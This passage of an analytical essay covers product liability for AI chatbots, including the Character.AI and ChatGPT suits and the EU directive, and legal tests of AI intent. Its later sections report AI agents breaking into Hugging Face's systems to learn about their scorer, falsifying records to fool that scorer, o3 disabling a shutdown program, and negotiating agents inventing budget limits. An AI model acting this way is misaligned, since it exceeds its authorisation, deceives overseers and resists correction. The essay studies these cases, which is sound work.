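Section 402A did not distinguish between kinds of defect. The American Law Institute did so in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998).

| Kind of defect | Example | What the injured person must show |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | One bottle has a crack that the others do not | This unit departed from its intended design |
| Design | Every lathe has screws that work loose | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk |
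| Warning | The label on a cleaning fluid does not mention that it gives off toxic gas when mixed with bleach | A reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk |

The manufacturer's care is irrelevant only in claims over manufacturing defects. A bottler that inspected every bottle with the best equipment would still have to pay for the harm caused by a cracked one. The court compares the bottle with the manufacturer's own design, so it does not have to decide how safe bottles in general should be.

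This comparison is impossible when the design itself is the problem, because every lathe has the same screws. Judges then need a standard from outside the company, and they usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed. Warnings raise a similar question, since a manufacturer cannot warn customers about a danger nobody could have foreseen.

Design liability still differs from negligence. A shop that sold the lathe may be liable even though it had no part in the design. But a manufacturer that has taken every reasonable precaution against foreseeable risks will usually win under either rule.

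### A design case with numbers

Greenman's case was already partly about alternative designs. His expert witnesses testified that the screws were inadequate and that better ways of fastening the machine together would have prevented the accident. Suppose the manufacturer sold 100,000 lathes and each injury cost $65,000, the amount of Greenman's award. Apart from the award, the figures in the table are invented.

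| Design | Extra cost | Expected injuries | Cost of injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screws | $0 | 10 | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| Better fastenings ($2 per lathe) | $200,000 | 2 | $130,000 | $330,000 |
| Better fastenings and a steel shield ($6 per lathe) | $600,000 | 1 | $65,000 | $665,000 |

The better fastenings cost $200,000 and prevent $520,000 of harm, so the original lathe is defective. The shield costs another $400,000 but prevents only $65,000 more harm, so a lathe is not defective for lacking it. By the same calculation, the farmer should hire a watcher but not a crew.

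If the manufacturer uses the better fastenings, the two people who are still injured will lose a design claim, though they would win under a rule that judged the manufacturer only by effects. They would also win under existing law if their lathes had left the factory with a cracked screw, however carefully the manufacturer had checked for cracks.

A real court would also consider whether a safer design made the product less useful. A shield that hid the wood from view might be a bad idea even if it were free.

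A product fails the older *consumer-expectation test*, from the official comments on section 402A, if it is more dangerous than an ordinary customer would expect. This test does not require the calculation described above. Greenman would win under it too, because an ordinary customer does not expect a lathe to throw wood at their head in normal use.

The two tests can give different results when a danger is obvious. A bandsaw without a guard might pass the consumer-expectation test because anyone can see that it may cut off a finger, even if a $5 guard would prevent most of the injuries. The consumer-expectation test is also unhelpful when customers have no definite expectations, for example about how a car's frame should bend in a crash at 50 miles per hour. California therefore allows claimants to use either test, but restricts the consumer-expectation test to products whose safety ordinary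 users can judge from experience. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's highest court kept the consumer-expectation test and declined to make claimants prove that a safer alternative existed.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, have sued OpenAI. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible for his death. The customer-expectations test suits this kind of claim, because most people would expect a chatbot not to encourage a teenager to harm himself. It works less well for claims about subtle errors in legal or medical advice, since some users treat a chatbot as an expert and others trust nothing it produces. A company could also weaken such claims by telling users to expect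 mistakes.

### What kind of defect a harmful output resembles

A harmful output arguably resembles a manufacturing defect. A developer does not intend its chatbot to encourage self-harm, so a reply that encourages it departs from the intended design, as a cracked bottle does. The same chatbot may answer a question well 999 times and badly once, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. If courts accepted this comparison, the developer would have to pay however careful it had been.

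The comparison is imperfect because the sound bottles and the cracked one are physically different, whereas the same model produces both the good replies and the bad one. Every copy of the model has the same tendency to produce an occasional bad reply, which points to a design defect. A copy that somebody had corrupted while installing it would be a closer equivalent of the cracked bottle.

Someone harmed by a chatbot could argue that its design was defective by comparing the whole system with a version that had different training, an age check or a second model to review its replies. No engineer wrote the sentence that did the harm, and generative AI developers may argue, as the National Law Review explains, that nobody can trace a particular output to a specific piece of programming, so the usual questions about a defective design and a feasible alternative do not fit. But Greenman's experts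 did not have to explain the exact path of the piece of wood. They only had to show that better fastenings would have held it.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous replies in 20 of every 100,000 conversations with distressed users, and a reviewing model would reduce this to 4. The court could weigh that reduction of 16 against the cost of the reviewing model and the number of harmless replies it would block. The claimant must also prove that the safeguard would have prevented the reply that did the harm. If that reply is equally likely to be any of the 20, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented it is 80%, which is enough in a civil case.

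A weaker safeguard might reduce the number of people harmed only from 20 to 12. It could still be worth having, but it would have had only a 40% chance of helping any one claimant. Each victim could therefore lose, even though the developer's failure to install it had harmed 8 of the 20. In some cases, evidence about the particular conversation might show whether the safeguard would have helped. Without such evidence, a developer may escape liability for omitting a series of modest safeguards.

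### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An American court considered some of these issues in the case of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it, exchanged romantic and sexual messages with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and withdrew from ordinary life. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the company that made the app, its two founders, and Google, which had employed the founders before and after their time at the company.

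In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which claims could proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A judge at this stage assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the decision did not establish what caused Sewell's death.

The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. Courts do not usually treat words, images or ideas as products, and have rejected product liability claims over the content of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But in an earlier case, a Florida judge treated Lyft's app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver. Conway followed this approach and treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

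Garcia could therefore complain that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that these alleged defects had made the harmful conversations possible. The distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to human mannerisms, because a character that stutters or insists it is a real person does so in words.

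The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. She relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in an earlier case about whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company leaves the decision to an AI model. The lack of human intention behind the words thus weakened the companies' defence. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment does protect a chatbot's output. If higher courts agree, most tort claims over chatbot conversations, including negligence claims, would probably fail.

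The case also shows how a court can apply different standards to one company. Garcia's claim that Google supplied a component of a defective product did not require proof of what Google knew, but her claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Conway allowed both claims to proceed, in the second case because Google's own researchers had allegedly reported the technology's dangers. She dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct that is intentional or reckless. The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, and the companies had not directed it at Garcia.

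No jury heard the evidence in Garcia's case, because Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several others. The terms were undisclosed, and the court filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The judge then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The earlier ruling is therefore a precedent for letting such claims begin, but not for deciding whether a chatbot is defective.

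### AI as a product since Garcia

Whether a chatbot is a product matters because a well-developed body of law applies if it is, and some people consider that law "highly punitive", according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Several companies have therefore continued to contest the product label. Google argued in May 2026 that chatbots' changing outputs are not suited to product liability, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In October, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

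Judges have let other cases continue without settling the issue. In February 2026, the California Superior Court brought together suits against OpenAI from around the state, including the Raine family's, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The National Law Review counts twelve cases, whose claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about a man who killed his mother and himself. But the dispute was about whether that suit should wait for a similar one in a state court.

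Claimants may not always need to show that what harmed them is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court was unwilling to extend product liability to social media. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend it. The verdict supports the view that negligence and design liability often lead to the same result, since the jurors could fault the companies' design choices without deciding whether a website is a product.

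Causation may be a greater obstacle than classification. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the judge in the Raine case had not yet ruled on duty, defect or causation. Many things contribute to a suicide, and a company can argue that the user would have died anyway. Warning claims face a further problem under Florida law, where a customer who ignored a product's existing warnings cannot blame the injury on the lack of better ones. Conway allowed the warning claim in *Garcia* because Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell away from the app if she had known the risks.

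### The European Union's new directive

European legislators have avoided much of the argument about whether AI is a product. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, includes software in its definition of a product and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

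A product is defective under Article 7 if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test resembles the American consumer-expectation test, but people may be entitled to more or less safety than they actually expect. Judges must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability to keep learning after release. A chatbot for children would therefore have to be safer than one for security researchers.

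The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but several rules make this easier:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
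- The court can also presume a defect or its connection to the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely.

These presumptions address Traynor's worry about proof without making the company liable for every injury, because the company can rebut any of them. If a family could not find out why a chatbot had encouraged a child to stop taking medicine, they could ask the developer for the chatbot's test results. If the developer refused, it would have to prove that the chatbot was not defective.

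Manufacturers also have a *state-of-the-art defence*, which excuses them if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. Unlike negligence, this defence depends on what anyone knew rather than on what a reasonable company would have known. Member states may restrict the defence, so a developer could be liable in one country for a flaw that would be excused in another.

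How much the defence protects AI developers will depend on how judges describe the defect. It may have been impossible to predict that a particular sequence of words would make a model ignore its safeguards, but every developer knows that such sequences exist. The German Federal Court of Justice faced a similar problem in 1995, after a reused mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. The manufacturer argued that no available technique could have found the hairline crack. Applying the earlier European rules, the court rejected the defence because manufacturers already knew that reused bottles could have such cracks. If judges apply this reasoning to AI, the defence will cover only new kinds of danger, not new examples of known ones.

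The directive compensates only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover its losses from an intrusion. As the UK Human Rights Blog notes, the European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped a wider range of victims, but withdrew it in 2025. The proposal would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Britain's equivalent product liability statute does not cover software, though the Law Commission is reviewing it.

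### Effects on safety and innovation

John McGinnis, a scholar quoted in JURIST, opposes strict liability for AI because it could discourage companies from deploying systems whose benefits are large but hard to see. For example, a grieving mother can appear in court, but nobody can identify everyone who felt less lonely because of a chatbot. This is a serious objection to making developers pay for all harm, but a weaker one to design liability, because courts already consider whether a safer design would sacrifice too much of the product's value. A jury may still give too little weight to benefits that nobody in the courtroom represents.

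Economists have measured how liability affects innovation in other industries. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. Low and moderate costs were associated with more research and more new products, and very high costs with less innovation. At the average level, liability costs raised research intensity by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid design claims. Because the study was observational, other differences between industries may explain part of the result.

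In studies of medical devices, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo also found that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), they found that inventors applied for fewer medical device patents after states limited doctors' liability. Doctors who worry about lawsuits are apparently willing to pay for safer equipment. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) examines the opposite effect. Patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them, and large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patenting of implants then fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices.

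The implant study points to a risk in suing everyone in an AI supply chain. A company that sells computing power or releases a small model for others to adapt might earn little from a chatbot and still face the cost of defending a lawsuit over it. The claim that Google supplied a component of Character.AI was much stronger than the claims against DuPont, because Google had allegedly contributed the underlying technology and known about its dangers. A rule that distinguishes these cases would harm innovation less than one that treats all suppliers alike.

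Innovation is useful only if the new products are worth having, so liability's effect on safety also matters. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that this effect is probably small for many widely sold products, because companies already fear regulators and losing customers. They reviewed studies of private aircraft, cars and a whooping cough vaccine, and found no clear evidence that lawsuits had reduced accidents. Getting a dollar to an injured person costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses, and many victims already have insurance.

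Goldberg and Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They considered the evidence about safety too weak to support such a broad conclusion, and pointed out that lawsuits can reveal dangers to customers and regulators. They also objected to judging the law only by its costs and benefits to society. In their view, a person injured by a defective product has been wronged and is entitled to hold the manufacturer to account, even if insurance has paid the hospital bill.

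Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for AI than for cars. Regulators have had decades to learn how cars fail, and buyers can compare crash test results. Customers know much less about how a chatbot will treat a vulnerable teenager, and people who aren't customers can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Nolan reports that Character.AI banned users under 18 from open-ended chats in October 2025 as the lawsuits mounted. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating such chatbots at the time, so the ban shows a company changing its design under outside pressure but is not clear evidence that liability works.

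### Which effects should count against an AI system

Product liability began as an attempt to avoid the question of fault, but judges soon went back to asking what a manufacturer could reasonably have done. Almost every useful product hurts somebody, so they could hardly base liability on harm alone. Hubinger's definition of impact alignment faces the same difficulty, because it leaves people to judge which actions are bad without giving them a standard.

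Suppose a medical chatbot advises a patient with mild chest pain to rest at home, and the patient dies of a heart attack. If the advice is judged by whether it departed from the developer's plan, as for a manufacturing defect, it is acceptable whenever the developer intended it, even if the plan was careless. If it is judged by what patients expect, it will probably look bad to anyone who knows the patient died. Comparing it with alternatives requires more information, because sending every such patient to hospital might have saved this one but could also delay treatment for people in greater danger.

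The comparison with alternatives is the best of the three for judging whether an action was bad, because it counts the harm a different policy would have done. But a court in a design case considers only alternatives the *developer* could have built, and that limit is wrong for judging the system. If nobody yet knew how to train a capable model that never deceives its users, a developer might have a good defence to a design claim, since no safer alternative was available. The model's lies would still be bad actions, and the model would not be impact aligned.

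## Defining and proving an AI system's intent

A court can decide whether a chatbot's design is defective without asking what the chatbot intended. Other questions depend on intent, such as whether a model that misled its users is likely to do so again. A developer trying to answer them needs a definition of intent that a machine could meet, and evidence that a particular machine met it.

### How courts infer intent

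In *R v Moloney*, an English murder case of the 1980s, a soldier shot his stepfather during a drunken contest over who was quicker with a shotgun. The trial judge told the jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. They had to work it out from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes this direction and points out that an investigator can at least look inside an algorithm.

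Gervais and Nay note that courts treat repeated conduct that adapts to obstacles as evidence of purpose. Someone who drops a lit match in a barn may have been careless, but carelessness is hard to believe if the match goes out and they light another, shielding it from the wind.

Concealment is another sign of intent. In *Spies v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a jury could infer an intent to evade tax from false entries, a second set of account books or hidden assets. Concealment suggests that people knew others would object, though people also hide things that are embarrassing but legal.

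Courts also consider how obvious the consequences were. In 1960 the House of Lords went too far, holding in *DPP v Smith* that people intend the natural consequences of their acts that a reasonable person would foresee. According to Ashton, the law soon abandoned this position because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Under the later case *R v Woollin*, jurors may infer intent from a side effect only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it.

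None of these inferences depends on what the defendant felt at the time, so an investigator can try to draw them about a machine. The result is *functional intent*, meaning intent inferred from how a system selects and adjusts its actions, with no claim about consciousness. But the inferences are less secure for machines. Jurors know roughly what any adult knows about guns and fires, whereas Ashton warns that algorithms vary in design, so there is no guarantee that a given one knows any particular fact.

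### Definitions a machine could meet

Ashton uses the legal rules to define intent for any agent that can choose actions, predict their results and prefer some results to others. An agent *directly intends* a result if four conditions hold:

- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the act could bring the result about.
- It aims at the result, or it had another option that it estimated was less likely to cause the result.

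An agent can directly intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that the shot will probably miss still intends to kill. An agent also directly intends any step that is necessary to reach its goal.

The second half of the last condition is too broad. Ashton defends it as what courts do in practice, because someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny meaning to hurt them. But every driver knows that a journey could end in a crash and that staying at home would make one less likely, so the condition, taken literally, implies that every driver directly intends to crash. Ashton recognises that a self-driving car built to avoid every such result might never drive. It would be better to treat having a safer option as evidence of an aim, while still requiring the aim itself.

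Under Ashton's definition, an agent *obliquely intends* a side effect if it believes the side effect is almost certain to follow from its act, or almost certain to follow if its plan succeeds. Suppose someone plants a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, and the bomb has a 30% chance of exploding. The passengers' deaths are not an almost certain result of planting the bomb, but they are almost certain if the plane is destroyed, which is what the bomber wants. The bomber therefore obliquely intends their deaths, even if the bomb is a fake supplied by the police, because the definition depends on the bomber's own beliefs.

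In 2018, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a different test that is *counterfactual*, meaning it is based on what the agent would have done if the facts had been different. In Ashton's loose summary, the agent intends the smallest set of outcomes that, if unobtainable, would have changed its best choice.

Suppose an AI agent manages a clinic's waiting list, and 50 patients on it have missed a phone call. The agent can call them again, which would show that ten no longer need treatment, or close all 50 files immediately. It closes the files, and 40 people who need treatment do not get it. The table compares two versions of this agent. One earns a point for each patient who leaves the list. The other earns a point for each person who needs treatment and goes without, because treatment costs the clinic money.

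| Situation | Agent rewarded for a shorter list | Agent rewarded for untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| The facts as they are | Closing earns 50, calling earns 10. It closes the files. | Closing earns 40, calling earns 0. It closes the files. |
| Closing the files would not shorten the list | Closing earns 0, calling earns 10. It calls. | Closing earns 40, calling earns 0. It closes the files. |
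| Another clinic would treat the 40 patients | Closing earns 50, calling earns 10. It closes the files. | Closing earns 0, calling earns 0. It has no reason to close them. |

Both agents do the same thing, so someone who saw only the closed files could not tell them apart. The counterfactuals show that one agent intends a shorter list and the other intends to leave people untreated.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues ask a closely related question, which is whether another act would have served the agent just as well if the outcome were going to happen anyway. If the list were going to shrink by 50 whatever happened, the first agent would gain nothing more by closing the files than by calling, so the shorter list was its reason for closing them. They applied their definition to language models as well as to simpler agents, inferring aims from behaviour.

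The counterfactual tests differ from the law over side effects. Ashton notes that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner always treat side effects as unintended, so the plane bomber does not intend the passengers' deaths. On their approach, the agent rewarded for a shorter list does not intend to leave anyone untreated. Ashton's approach would find that the agent obliquely intends to leave patients untreated if it was almost certain that they needed treatment. If it had wrongly predicted that people who miss calls have recovered, it would have neither direct nor oblique intent.

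The counterfactual test is more informative for a developer deciding how to repair the agent. Changing how the clinic counts its list might fix the first agent, but the second would probably find another way to deny treatment. The test should not be the only one, however, because an agent that knowingly leaves 40 people without care to improve a number is dangerous even if it gains nothing from their suffering.

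Real language models do not come with a visible list of points for each outcome. An investigator has to change the situation and run the model again, many times, because its choices vary. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, offers a way to measure intent when outcomes are uncertain. The *intention quotient* for an event is

(P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

where P is the probability of the event given how the agent behaves, and Pmin and Pmax are the lowest and highest probabilities that it could have produced. Suppose a self-driving car could have made a collision with a pedestrian as unlikely as 10% or as likely as 90%, and the way it drove made the probability 74%. The quotient is 64/80, or 0.8, so the car drove much as it would have if it had been trying to hit the pedestrian.

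A high quotient could still be a coincidence, for instance if the quickest route happened to cross the pedestrian's path. The method therefore varies the scene to see whether the quotient stays high. It also measures how much influence the car had, since a high quotient means little if no action by the car could have changed the risk by more than 1%.

### Experiments on persistence and bluffing

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether current AI agents show the signs that courts use to infer intent. In the first, they told a coding agent to build a web server with a login system, then introduced faults as it worked. The faults were missing software, missing file permissions, a network port already in use, and corrupted settings. The researchers varied their order and severity across 50 trials.

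The agent did not switch to a different goal in any trial. It almost never repeated a failed command, and instead tried another method, sometimes rewriting the program in another language. When it gave up, it reported that the faults had made the task impossible. In several of these trials, it had already written a complete program but could not run it because of the faults.

The agent succeeded most often when all four kinds of fault were present. Gervais and Nay suggest that small repairs could not work in that case, so the agent had to change its whole approach. With only 50 trials spread over several levels of severity, chance could also explain the pattern.

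In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in each of 100 sessions. The buyer's instructions were to keep the cost low, stay flexible and obtain the source code. The seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither agent had a template or a list of tactics. Every session ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted exchanges. But the agents invented budget limits and claimed cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

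These results are good evidence that an AI agent's behaviour can be organised around a goal. The coding experiment is weaker evidence that the agent would keep pursuing its goal if another goal conflicted with it, because it had a single assigned task and apparently had no reason to do anything else. The experiments also lack an independent check. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, built them, ran them and first evaluated the results, with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as another example of AI autonomy, but it also means that an AI system produced much of the evidence about AI intent.

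Persistence at an assigned task shows purpose but not *wrongful* purpose. If a locksmith and a burglar each try five tools on a lock, their persistence proves that neither opened the door by accident. To distinguish them, a court has to know whether the owner asked for the door to be opened and whether the person with the tools believed the owner had. In the coding experiment, the person who assigned the task wanted the server built, so the agent's determination was what a good employee would show.

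The negotiations come closer to wrongdoing. Opening with a high price is ordinary bargaining, but inventing a budget limit is a false statement of fact. As Ashton describes it, the English tort of deceit requires a factual claim the speaker knows is false, an intention that the other side will act on it, and harm to the other side when it does. An agent whose instructions mention no budget limit has no basis for claiming one. But it may treat the exercise as a role-play in which it can make up such details, which would cast doubt on whether it was trying to deceive anyone.

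A counterfactual test could help settle this. An experimenter could tell the agent that the other side will ignore any claim about budgets. If the agent then stops inventing limits, it was probably using them to influence the price. In a separate test, the experimenter could tell the agent that every factual claim must be true. If it still invented a limit, it could hardly have misunderstood the rules.

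### Operational agency and functional intentionality

Two other proposals from 2026 turn such signs into a procedure. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose examining an AI system after it has caused harm. They treat its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for reasonable care. They then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide responsibility among the human participants.

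In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for nothing illegal, and nobody can sue the agents. The graph is supposed to show which human decisions made the copying likely, such as a developer's choice to let the system create new agents without asking permission.

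Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, would measure a system before it causes harm. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores five characteristics from 0 to 4:

- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable goal
- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or starting actions without being prompted
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan despite interruptions
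- coherence, or choosing steps that fit together and serve the goal

The average places the system at one of five levels. A system that scores 3.0 reaches the second-highest level, which might justify requiring human approval for important actions or limiting its access to outside tools. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that score for a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises a lawyer's contracts with little supervision. They describe the test as an unvalidated proposal with provisional thresholds, and warn that a system might behave differently when it is being scored.

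Averaging can also hide important differences. A system that scores 4 for purpose, volition and commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight has the same average as one that scores 3 for everything, but the first system pursues its goals vigorously without anticipating any consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari partly deal with this by recommending different restrictions for different combinations of scores, so the separate scores are more useful than the overall level.

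The test measures how capable a system is of acting intentionally, not what it intended on a particular occasion. The two clinic agents would probably score the same, because both pursue a stable goal, predict results and act without prompting. Mukherjee and Chang's method applies to a particular event, so it could be used to assess whether the agent that closed the files had predicted that the patients would go untreated. Its third element concerns the people who built and deployed the system, since a missing safeguard is evidence of their carelessness, not of the system's aim.

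Gervais and Nay's own legal test also mixes the two subjects. Courts would consider an AI system's autonomy, its persistence, how far its design encourages reliance, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it is deployed. Only autonomy and persistence describe how the system pursues goals. Moving a chatbot from a game to a hospital may be a good reason to hold the hospital to a higher standard, but it does not change what the chatbot was trying to do. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors justify treating conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without establishing what the system actually intended.

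### What the Hugging Face agents knew and wanted

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides much richer evidence than these experiments. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working out what to do. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

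The investigators concluded that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agents' instructions had warned that any method other than exploiting the specified flaw would fail. The investigators found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the exercise. Some agents expressed ethical doubts, but these doubts very rarely changed what they did.

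To study motives, METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted information about the program that would score their work, or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six wanted shared computing resources or passwords, 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. These two motives overlap, because agents could also use earlier attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

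Some agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers had reasoned that other agents' hidden records might contain something useful even if all their attempts had failed. A person can also act intentionally with only a vague idea of what the act will achieve, as a burglar does when searching a desk in the hope of finding something valuable.

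One event during the attack resembles a counterfactual test. An important coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also control the programs the agents were meant to break into. When other agents found no such connection, it apparently lost interest. This fits the view that it cared about Hugging Face only as a means to something else. However, its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

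Other agents kept working when they could no longer expect to benefit. Some believed they had already spoiled their own chances of a good score, or risked spoiling them, and ran experiments so that the others could learn from the results. Each agent's goal of passing its own test therefore does not fully explain what the agents did.

Under Ashton's definitions, the agents directly intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, because this was a necessary step towards the information they wanted. Their lack of any wish to harm the company does not change this. The evidence also suggests that they knew they lacked permission, which is the kind of knowledge that was in dispute in Morissette and Ruan. It is less clear whether they obliquely intended the company's disruption and expense, because METR reported what the agents wanted and what they knew to be off limits, but not whether they predicted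 these effects.

The finding about what the agents knew rests on samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, which METR searched using AI. Even if none of 30 randomly chosen transcripts showed an agent that believed the attack was allowed, nearly one in ten of all the transcripts could still show one. METR also did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and copies of it had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that even this summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the action. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule it out.

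Other limits came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information from the published report, though METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The investigators found no larger falsifications, but a successful one might have left no trace.

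### Confusion and conflicting instructions

Behaviour that looks like defiance may come from a misunderstanding, and a 2025 dispute shows how to investigate this. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Some people saw this as a sign of a drive for self-preservation.

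Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models interfered because two instructions conflicted. The models were told to finish the problems, but also to allow a shutdown that would make finishing impossible. When the researchers told the models clearly that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. Palisade later clarified its own instructions and reported that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered in some cases. Ambiguous instructions therefore seem to explain much of the original behaviour, but perhaps not all of it.

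Two features of the Hugging Face incident support an explanation of this kind. The hacking test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into using the required flaw, so many agents had an instruction they could not follow. Agents also sent one another requests and assignments, which they may have treated as instructions. A researcher told METR that the models' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which might have led them to give these messages too much authority.

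The impossible tasks help explain why the agents looked for a way to cheat, but they do not show that the agents thought cheating was allowed. A student who steals the marking scheme because an exam question is impossible still understands the rules. The messages from other agents support the confusion theory better. But only a quarter of the 100 agents gave an assignment as one of their reasons, and one agent noted that the shared message board was risky because nothing in the task told the agents to help each other.

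On present evidence, confusion is unlikely to be the main explanation for the attack, though it may explain why some agents took part. The instructions were also clearer than in Palisade's original test, because they named the permitted method and ruled out the others.

The best way to settle the matter would be to repeat the situation with one change. Investigators could tell the agents that messages from other agents carry no authority, and see whether they still joined an attack. They could also give every agent a task it was able to complete. METR could not run these tests on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed it to researchers. Somebody could run them on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results might not apply to the internal model.

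### Written reasoning and internal states as evidence

METR's conclusions about knowledge and motive depend heavily on chains of thought. Apart from an occasional diary, courts have no comparable record of a human defendant's deliberations. One reason to take the chains of thought seriously is that the agents showed no interest in changing them, although they were very interested in falsifying records of what they had done. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. People are usually more candid when they do not expect anyone to hold their words against them, and a model may also be more candid if it has not learned to write its reasoning for an evaluator.

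The agents' reasons for falsifying records also affect what the concealment proves. In every case METR saw, the written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. This is evidence that the agents knew their method would not count as a legitimate solution, but weaker evidence that they planned to escape human control.

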